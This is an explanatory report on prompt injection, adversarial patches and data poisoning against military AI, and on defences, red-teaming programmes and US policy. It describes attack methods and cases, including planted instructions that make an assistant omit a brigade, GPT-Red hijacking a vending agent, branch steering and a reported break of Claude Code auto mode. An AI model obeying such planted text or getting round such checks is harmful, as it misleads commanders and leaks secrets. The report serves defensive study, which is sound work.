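Language models also give different answers to the same input. The software usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, and even when it doesn't, rounding differences between computers can change the result. Investigators therefore need repeated runs. If the assistant omitted the brigade in 25% of runs with the captured supply report and 5% of runs without it, they would expect about 12 omissions in 50 runs with the report and two or three in 50 runs without it, which is a clear difference. Testing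 all forty items this way would take around 2,000 runs, which is feasible. But if the planted line works only once in 500 runs, there is a 90% chance (0.998⁵⁰) that 50 runs with the report will show no omissions, and the investigators might wrongly conclude that the report was harmless. An attack that rarely works is hard to reproduce, so as attacks succeed less often against recent models, the remaining successes may become harder to explain.

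These experiments require a record of the original run, including the source items, any web pages the assistant fetched, its instructions, its settings and the exact version of the model. A cell that saved only the finished summary could not repeat the run, and the opponent may have edited the web pages since. Vendors also replace models often, and a rerun on a newer version might not reproduce an attack that worked on the older one. In PromptArmor's tests, attacks worked far less often against a newer version of Grok than against an older one. An image detector is easier to investigate if someone has kept the image, because an analyst can look at it.

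With access to the weights, investigators can also examine the model's internal values. In *causal tracing*, they run the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, those values helped cause the error. Another tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal values. Anthropic also uses probes to catch planted instructions as they arrive.

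*Readable Before Actionable* applies these methods to prompt injection in fairly small open models. It cautions that probe scores from its simpler test, which used 480 artificial prompts, do not count as results on a stricter test that reverses roles and formats. A probe can look accurate because it has learned how the attacks are formatted, and may then fail on an attack with a different layout. These tools can show which part of an input influenced an answer, but not who wrote that part. They are also of little use to an armed force whose vendor keeps the weights secret.

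Poisoned training data is even harder to investigate, because the damage happened long before anyone saw the error. Hershkovitz points out that defenders usually have no clean version of the model to compare with the suspect one. He calls methods for tracing the source of poisoning, or removing its effects, immature and costly. He writes that at realistic levels of poisoning, the best detectors do little better than guessing, but the only study he cites for this is about models that write code.

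### Attack or malfunction?

Suppose investigators know what went wrong and want to know whether someone caused it. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

odds(attack | *E*) = odds(attack) × *P*(*E* | attack) / *P*(*E* | malfunction)

*E* is the evidence, such as a missed launcher or a strange sentence in a report. If an attack and a malfunction are equally likely to produce that evidence, the fraction is 1, and investigators can't use the evidence to tell which one occurred. A launcher missed in bad light, with no paint or patch visible in the image, is nearly such a case.

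Prompt injection can leave better evidence than an attack on an image detector, provided that the cell still has the document. Hardly anyone would accidentally write pale text telling software to ignore a brigade, so finding that instruction in the captured supply report would almost prove an attack. A false notice that a runway has reopened falls between these two cases, since a careless clerk could have written it. The attacks that were hardest for models to spot in Brooker's study would therefore also be among the hardest to prove.

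Proof of an attack does not identify the attacker. An attack through a web page is harder to attribute than one through a file on an opponent's laptop, because almost anyone could have posted the page and only a few people could have edited the file. Kunertova warns that the effects of cyberattacks on military AI can be difficult to assess and attribute as they happen, which increases the risk of miscalculation. If a state mistakes a malfunction for an attack, it may retaliate for something its opponent did not do. Her conclusions are expert judgement based on interviews, a workshop and imagined scenarios, and they do not measure how often attribution fails. In the scenario she considers most plausible, better engineering and wider knowledge of AI shorten the time it takes to detect and attribute an attack.

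## Defences and what each one stops

An attack on an AI model may leave no clear trace, so defenders have good reason to block attacks or limit the harm from those that succeed. They can change the model, screen its inputs, restrict what it can do, or check its output against a different kind of sensor. Researchers have tested most of these defences on civilian tasks.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds an attacker to the usual search for the weights *θ* that give a model the lowest loss:

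min over *θ* of E[ max over *d* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*; *θ*), *y*) ], where ‖*d*‖ ≤ *ε*

E is the average over training images *x* and their correct labels *y*. For each image, the inner step searches for the change *d*, no larger than *ε*, that maximises the loss *L*. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. If the inner step takes ten gradient calculations, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

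In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues tested adversarial training on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They let the attack change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the same limit van Lier and colleagues used for their overlay on footage of military vehicles. The training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%.

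The trained model still got more than half of the attacked pictures wrong. Training also prepares a model only for the kinds of change used in the inner step. A detector trained on faint overlays may still miss a launcher with a printed patch on its roof. The developer can train on patches too, but the opponent can then look for a kind of pattern the developer left out.

### GPT-Red

The inner step is harder for language models because a sentence can't be changed by a tiny amount, as the brightness of a pixel can. An attacker mostly has to write new wordings and try them. Developers have trained models on attacks that people wrote, but a model can learn to resist those wordings and remain vulnerable to others. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to write the attacks.

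GPT-Red, an attacking model, trains against several defending models in a process called *self-play*. In each round, software picks a task for a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send out private data. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, reads the responses and submits its best version. Software rejects any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task. The training software then updates both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

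In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including its own past models up to GPT-5.5, so that the attacker, GPT-Red, had to find the weaknesses of each. The training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, an amount that few organisations outside the leading labs could match.

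OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) compares its attacker model, GPT-Red, with human attackers on scenarios from a public competition. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and the people found one in 13%. Some of this gap probably comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not tried.

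A second test is closer to what a military opponent might do. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. An opponent that practised on a public version of one of GenAI.mil's models would probably know less about the surrounding software than GPT-Red did.

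OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. On these and other attacks and tasks held out of training, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though scoring errors make 100% unreachable on some of the tests. In OpenAI's wider tests of indirect injection, 3.77% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra and reported that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means that successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480.

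OpenAI ran these tests itself, using the same attacker it trains against, and Astra did less well on Gray Swan's outside benchmark. Astra differs from Sol in other ways, so training against GPT-Red may not explain the whole improvement. The training seems to have reduced usefulness very little, since OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities in GPT-5.6.

The paper's examples of attack goals are stealing data, running untrusted code and destroying files. Its results, like Gray Swan's, are therefore little guide to whether an attacker could get an assistant to leave a brigade out of a summary. GPT-Red also had less training on attacks inside images, which matters if an assistant reads captured documents as scanned pages.

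### Certified robustness

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against untried attacks, but *randomised smoothing* guarantees that no change to an image up to a calculated size will alter the output label. Software adds different random noise to many copies of the image, the model labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the output.

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. Suppose the model gives noisy copies the top label with probability at least *p*A, and any other label with probability at most *p*B. Then no change to the image smaller than

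*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

can alter the output. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 2.33 for a probability of 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With *σ* = 0.5 and those two probabilities, *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the shifted copies could equally have come from the original image, so the vote can't swing far.

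The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. In the linear example earlier, the attacker changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, so the size of the change was √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. This is below 1.16, so the smoothed model would keep its label.

A patch changes far fewer pixels, but by as much as the attacker likes. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1, and turning two white is a change of √2, or 1.41, which is outside the guarantee. A patch 36 pixels square, about as wide as Shrestha and colleagues' two-metre decal, makes a change of 18 if it alters every pixel by half the brightness range. Covering that at the same probabilities would require a *σ* of about 7.7, and noise that strong would hide the launcher as well as the patch. A patch outside the guarantee may still fail to fool the model, but its failure is no longer mathematically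 guaranteed.

Smoothing also leaves many images without a certified correct label and takes a lot of computation. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, who proved the formula in 2019, could certify correct labels for 49% of photographs in a standard test, against changes of size up to 0.5. An ordinary network of the same type labels about three-quarters of them correctly when nobody attacks it. The software must estimate *p*A by sampling, and to show with 99.9% confidence that *p*A is at least 0.99, it needs almost 700 noisy copies of each image, even if the model gives every copy the same label. This processing is a heavy load for armed forces that already collect more imagery than they can review.

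Other methods do protect against patches. One makes several copies of the image and masks a different part of each, so that at least one copy contains none of the patch. If the model labels every copy the same way, the patch cannot have determined the label. But in an overhead image, a mask large enough to hide a patch on a launcher's roof might also hide the launcher. None of these guarantees helps against a good decoy, because a model that labels the decoy a launcher is responding correctly to what the image shows.

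### Filters and surface cues

A filter is separate software, often a small model, that screens text before the main model reads it. Developers can also train the main model further, or *fine-tune* it, on examples of attacks and harmless text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that both defences often react to features that known attacks happen to share, and reject harmless text with the same features.

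One such feature is position, because planted instructions in the training examples tend to come late in the prompt. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 fine-tuned with the StruQ defence refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without StruQ, the model refused 0.5% of the first and 4% of the second. A model that behaves this way would be a poor choice for an intelligence cell that puts forty reports in one prompt, although the models in the study were fairly small and old.

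Words common in attacks can also trigger a filter when the prompt is harmless. LakeraGuard, a commercial product, flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing such words. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to those words, but the two sets contained different prompts. When they removed the words from the second set, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%, so the words explain only about 11 percentage points of the gap. The words mattered more for another filter, ProtectAIv2, whose rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%.

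Captured military orders are full of commands, including some to override earlier orders. A filter that discards documents containing such commands could cause a missed warning. An opponent that knew this might add suspicious wording to genuine documents so that the filter would discard them.

Filters also miss attacks. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries before one works. Logging is less useful if the opponent can practise on a public model, where the defender can't see the failures. Adversarial patch detectors have a similar weakness to phrase lists. Van Etten's did well on familiar patterns but missed two unfamiliar ones.

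Low attack success rates in a defence's original paper are often misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero rates in their original papers. A buyer should therefore ask who attacked a filter in testing and whether they knew how it worked.

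### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, limits what planted text can do even when it fools a model. It builds on an earlier design by Willison. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, explains the design.

CaMeL uses two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request but no untrusted material, and writes a short program that sets out every step. The reader extracts information from untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a set of rules before every tool call. A planted instruction can change what the reader extracts, but it cannot add a step to the program.

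Suppose an analyst asks the intelligence cell's assistant to summarise the morning's forty items and save the result. The planner writes a program that opens each item, has the reader list the units and their movements, merges the lists and saves a summary. An instruction in the captured supply report to retrieve the informants' files has no effect, because the program contains no step that searches those files.

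The instruction to leave out the 4th Brigade is harder to stop. It could make the reader omit the brigade when extracting data from the supply report. The two patrol reports will still put the brigade on the list if the reader handles each item separately and ordinary code merges fixed fields such as unit, place and time. But if the reader takes in all forty items at once and writes the summary as prose, the planted line could remove the brigade from the summary.

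This protection makes the assistant less useful. The planner has to write code without seeing the documents, so it can't plan for a request such as "follow up anything unusual", where the right steps depend on what the documents contain. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave teams of agents 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL cut the share they completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

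Those tests left out CaMeL's rules on data, which further reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the rules on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in a banking test. *AgentDojo*, a common benchmark for prompt injection, includes 97 tasks that contain no attack. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL, using a small Claude model, completed 49 of them and blocked at least 17 others. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the rival completed 59.

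On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. But nearly all of the 12.9% came from two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its own tests partly because leading models now resist the benchmark's stock attacks without a defence. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it than these results, because it does not depend on the planted text having familiar wording.

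Some attacks still got past CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, all by moving from one agent to another. For example, one of the cell's agents might read captured documents and ask a second agent to message a neighbouring unit. If the first agent pastes extracted text into its request, the second agent's planner treats that text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by passing untrusted data through a separate channel that the second planner cannot access. None of the benchmark's attacks then succeeded, but the average task completion rate fell by a further 3.2 percentage points.

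Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program sets a marker to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a secret file mentions a certain village. CaMeL labels the marker secret only if the change happens, so a marker left at "no" stays public even though it reveals that the file doesn't mention the village. Garby and colleagues built a programming language that closes this gap, with computer-checked proofs. An agent written in it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its data rules turned off.

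False data can also determine which planned step comes next. A warning assistant's program might alert the duty officer if a report describes a launch, and otherwise file the report. An opponent who plants a false report can trigger the alert without giving the model any instruction. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and found that some of these attacks still worked despite additional defences. The study also applied CaMeL's split to agents that operate a graphical interface, and the larger models kept at most 57% of their performance.

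CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program against rules about the order of steps before any step runs. One rule requires human approval before the agent disconnects a computer, and another requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident it opens. A warning cell could require every reported launch to reach an officer, but that rule would not help if the reader failed to extract the launch from the report. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this gap because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express.

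### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a simpler limit. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session unless a person supervises it:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The rule draws on Willison's three conditions for a leak, but its last property also covers actions such as deleting a file, so the rule limits hijacking as well as leaks.

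Under the rule, the intelligence cell's assistant could read both captured papers and secret files and draft a summary, but a person would have to approve the summary before the assistant saved or sent it. Saving counts as a change, and an important one if the next morning's assistant will retrieve the summary. A second assistant could search the web and send requests to websites if it had no access to secrets. A third could search secret files and send messages if it read only trusted material, which would exclude staff reports that quote the opponent's documents.

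Meta also allows an agent to switch between these arrangements if the switch blocks the attack. For example, an assistant could collect web pages, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening the secret files. An instruction planted in a page could still affect the summary, but the assistant could no longer send secrets to the opponent.

David C cites the stricter idea that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. If the enemy wrote a captured document, a model reading it should have no access to tools or secret files.

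Meta gives no test results for its rule. The main drawback is the time people spend on approvals, and Meta warns that users may confirm an action without looking at it. Meta also says the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answer, so an assistant could follow the rule and still leave out the 4th Brigade.

### Two unlike sensors

A second sensor that observes the object in a different way can expose a false report that gets past every other defence. To fool both a camera and a radar, an opponent needs a decoy launcher with the right shape and the right radar echoes. If the sensors watch for long enough, the decoy also has to move like a launcher. Faking a missile launch is much harder, because the opponent would have to fake the rocket's heat and then a radar track that starts in the right place at the right time and follows a path a missile could fly.

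A trick that works on one sensor may have no effect on another, or may even help it detect the target. A printed roof patch barely changes a radar echo, and the corner reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues used to confuse a radar model would make the launcher brighter in the radar image. Crumpled foil can look cold to a thermal camera but reflects radar well. These conflicts can be overcome, though, as manufacturers already sell inflatable decoys that imitate a vehicle's appearance, heat and radar echo.

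A single object can also go undetected by two sensors. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues shaped an obstacle so that driverless-car software combining a camera and a laser scanner would miss it. Their white-box attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for raising an alert. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of fooling each sensor, whether by hiding a real launcher or faking one, and the two chances are independent.

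| Rule for raising an alert | Attacker hides a real launcher | Attacker fakes a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 4% | 36% |
| Both sensors must agree | 36% | 4% |

Neither rule protects well against both attacks. A sensible compromise is to have a person investigate whenever either sensor reports something, and to raise a full alert only when both do. This takes staff time and requires a second sensor, which may not cover the same place at the right moment. The figures assume that the sensors fail independently, which may not be true if they share software, as in the probability example.

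### Defences against the three harms

The table sets each defence against the three harms described at the start.

| Defence | Hijacked tool | Distorted warning | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Makes injections succeed less often | Helps against the kinds of image change used in training; little evidence on slanted summaries | Makes injections succeed less often |
| Randomised smoothing | No effect | Guarantees the label against small changes to an image, but not against patches or decoys | No effect |
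| Injection filters | Stop familiar attacks; adaptive attacks often get through | May block planted instructions, but also genuine reports | Stop familiar attacks; adaptive attacks often get through |
| CaMeL | Stops planted text from adding actions, unless it passes to another agent as an instruction | False data can still change a summary or trigger a planned step | Stops unplanned transfers; its data rules restrict planned ones, with some gaps |
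| Rule of Two | Requires human approval for the riskiest combination of powers | No protection | Blocks the route out or requires approval |
| Unlike sensors | No effect | Strong protection if the sensors and their software fail independently and the alert rule suits the threat | No effect |

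## Military testing and rules

A military can use a *red team* to attack its own tools and find their weaknesses before an opponent does. In 1997 a team from the US National Security Agency simulated coordinated attacks on military networks and US infrastructure, using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden tampering with AI models, proposes that the US government fund similar exercises against the systems of leading AI companies.

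A red team could test the intelligence cell's assistant by slipping several versions of the doctored supply report into the morning's forty items. The team would check whether the summary still mentioned the 4th Brigade and, if not, whether anyone noticed before it reached the commander. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red teams look for flaws in a single model and neglect how models, users and their surroundings interact. A test of the model alone would show whether it followed the planted instruction, but not whether the analyst caught the omission.

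Staffing such a red team is difficult. According to *AI Integrity*, ordinary cybersecurity teams rarely know how to attack machine-learning models, while specialists in those attacks may lack the skills of a state's intelligence service. The study also leaves open how a red team could test for poisoned training data.

### GARD

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an earlier programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to find defences against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, most defences worked only against particular attacks, and researchers tested them with simplistic measures. The programme also produced public tools, including Armory, a platform for repeatable tests, and a set of images for studying physical patches.

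In March 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said the agency had passed some of these tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD that fiscal year and nothing for the next, because the work was ending. Turek called the defences state of the art but gave no figures for how well they worked. The problem GARD set out to solve remains, since adaptive attacks still broke most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025.

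### SABER

In March 2025 DARPA invited proposals for a successor of sorts, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Researchers had mostly tested attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA writes in *SABER* that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme mainly aims to build a red team that can attack military AI in realistic conditions and to develop a process other teams can reuse.

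Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the SABER programme, described its method in a presentation to bidders (Bastian 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). The red team combines physical tricks, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare. It can attack at eight points, including the scenes that supply training data, the sensors, the data links and the model itself. A hack counts only if it makes the AI fail, so simply crashing the vehicle's computer is outside the programme.

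The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on rough terrain, and in the other it tries to make a drone fail its mission. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target, which would help show how much an attack depends on inside access. The team must also consider several sensors, such as the vehicle's cameras and laser scanner.

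Bastian's slides score the red team with

*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

For the ground vehicle, *P* is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. If the weights are equal and *T* and *C* are both 0.5, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed scores 2, and one that cuts it to a quarter scores 2.4. That is a 20% improvement, which the programme requires by the third experiment of each exercise.

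Counting time and cost is sensible, because an opponent will compare an optimised pattern with a tarp, but the ranking of attacks depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, an attack that had no effect would score 2.5 if *T* and *C* were both 0.1, beating the attack that cut the vehicle's speed to a quarter. The slides give no values for the weights, but they do mark a limit on which attacks count as feasible, which might exclude such cases.

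No SABER results appear to be public. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. The schedule allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. If the schedule began with BAE's contract, that exercise would end around March 2027. Part of the programme is classified, so DARPA may not publish its most useful findings.

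Even good results would leave much untested, because the exercises cover recognition models but not models that generate text, and neither exercise involves a missile-warning system. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that industry was already red-teaming language models but was neglecting older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. SABER's results should therefore be more informative about a detector that looks for missile launchers than about an assistant that summarises captured documents.

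### Testing the models on GenAI.mil

OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's chat platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). According to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the Pentagon added it on 31 August "after months of security testing". No results from that testing appear to be public, so outsiders don't know whether testers tried prompt injection through planted documents, how many attempts they made or how many worked.

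The models' Impact Level 5 clearance does not fill this gap, because that standard mainly covers the cloud service hosting a model, including who can log in and how the provider separates military data from other customers' data.

An earlier pilot gives some idea of how much the Pentagon discloses about its AI tests. Its AI office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence tested language models for summarising clinical notes and for a medical advice chatbot. They found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases (Defense One, *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, 2025). Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the exercise covered three well-known models and found demographic biases, but shared little else. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts produced it or how many of the problems were serious.

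Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has argued that independent assessment of companies' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* likewise urges the Pentagon to run its own tests, including red-teaming before deployment, instead of relying on vendors. Such testing becomes more important as models gain the ability to act. Through Project Griffin, the Army aims to build agents that read data from its network sensors and automatically respond to intruders. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (DefenseScoop, 2026) warned that if opponents attack those agents, "now we're exposed".

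### Zero successes in 720 attempts

A system can score very well on a test and still be vulnerable to an attack the test missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt injection test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test targeted Claude Code, a programming agent, in a mode where software instead of the user approves each action. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported attack success rates of 60% to 80% against the same model and mode in a small sample.

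Both results can be right. If *s*(*a*) is the probability that attack *a* succeeds, a fixed test of *n* attacks estimates the average

(1/*n*) Σ *s*(*aᵢ*)

while an opponent looks for the attack with the highest *s*(*a*). Suppose that out of 1,000 possible attacks, one works 80% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.08%, and a test of 72 attacks picked at random has only a 7% chance of including the one that works. An opponent who finds it will succeed four times out of five.

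Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic points out that every model in the test therefore faced attacks it had not seen before, which makes the comparison fair. But the attacks were also not adapted to Opus 5 and its automatic checks, the combination Rehberger set out to break. His sample is too small to establish an exact success rate, but a few successes are enough to show that the rate for his attack is not close to zero.

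The sample size also limits what can be concluded from finding no successful attacks. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 0.4% for 720 attempts. But ten runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective number of attempts may be closer to 72, which raises the limit to about 4%. Neither limit covers attacks unlike those in the test.

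The result also does not show how much the automatic checks helped, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models rarely succeeded even with the checks off. The average success rate was 0.09%, which amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the three Claude models in the test.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is a better model for military testing. Apollo built attacks to find where the automatic checks failed, and Anthropic strengthened the checks in response. Apollo then tested them on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved checks caught about half of the attacks that the original checks had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original checks had caught. Over both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. An armed force could likewise keep some of its attacks secret from the vendor, so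 that the vendor could not raise its score by fixing only the examples it had been shown.

### Directive 3000.09 and decision-support tools

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires tests showing that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, which is the kind of test a decision-support tool most needs.

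*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. They think policymakers have neglected these tools because a person still makes the decision. They consider this reasoning flawed because the software has already shaped the options by the time the person sees them. For example, a commander cannot decide how to respond to a launcher that the software has left off the map.

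One proposal would extend the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement that uses AI for targeting, and to require operators to carefully review every target the AI suggests. The software would also have to keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review it as a means or method of warfare.

The gap may be narrower than the memo suggests. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that cue operators to potential targets or prioritize them, so software built into a weapon may fall under the directive even when a person selects the target. A general platform such as Maven, which serves many units and weapons, is harder to fit into that definition. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI apply beyond weapons and call for testing of security and effectiveness, but they are only a few sentences long and set no pass mark.

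In his commentary for CNAS, Scharre rejects the objection that more rules would slow adoption. He blames the delays on slow purchasing, bureaucracy and military culture, and writes that the Pentagon's methods for assuring AI "will need to catch up".

The proposal for careful review has a practical weakness, because reviewers can miss clear dangers, especially after many requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject a coding agent's commands, and swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for automatic checks, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers' own work was not at stake. Even so, an officer approving a long list of targets could tire in the same way, and automation bias would make matters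 worse.

The memo's proposals also apply more to targeting than to warning. If an assistant left the 4th Brigade out of a summary, there would be no suggested target for anyone to review.

### Duties in US law and principles elsewhere

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, went further than the directive. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI and machine learning. The policy must address threats specific to AI, including prompt injection, model tampering and data leakage. Section 1513 calls for security standards that the Pentagon can impose on its AI contractors. Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models across the department and write a standard method for doing so by June 2027. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing in the meantime, because commanders are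 already using the tools.

These duties cover decision-support tools, but the law sets no maximum attack success rate and does not require the Pentagon to publish test results. A policy could satisfy Section 1512 by requiring a test like the one in which all 720 attempts failed.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to test the security and robustness of their AI throughout its life. Britain's *Dependable AI in Defence*, a 2024 Ministry of Defence policy, applies to the ministry's AI generally, not only to weapons. China's 2021 position paper on military AI urges states to keep weapon systems under human control and ensure that people can stop them at any time. It is a diplomatic paper, not an order to Chinese forces, and gives little indication of how those forces test their own tools.

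### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain had promised in 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons.

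A person can keep full control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and still act on a false warning. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which covers the warning as well as the decision itself. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint statement that year. But an officer who passes on what a display of combined sensor data shows also counts as human involvement, even if the display is wrong. In 1979 and 1980, officers exposed false alarms by contacting the sensor sites directly. These pledges don't require states to preserve that option or give other states a way to check compliance.

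### Who is responsible for a safe model?

In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models. He was talking about models that could serve as cyber weapons, and named Anthropic's Mythos (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). His remark does not settle who must protect a military assistant from a planted document.

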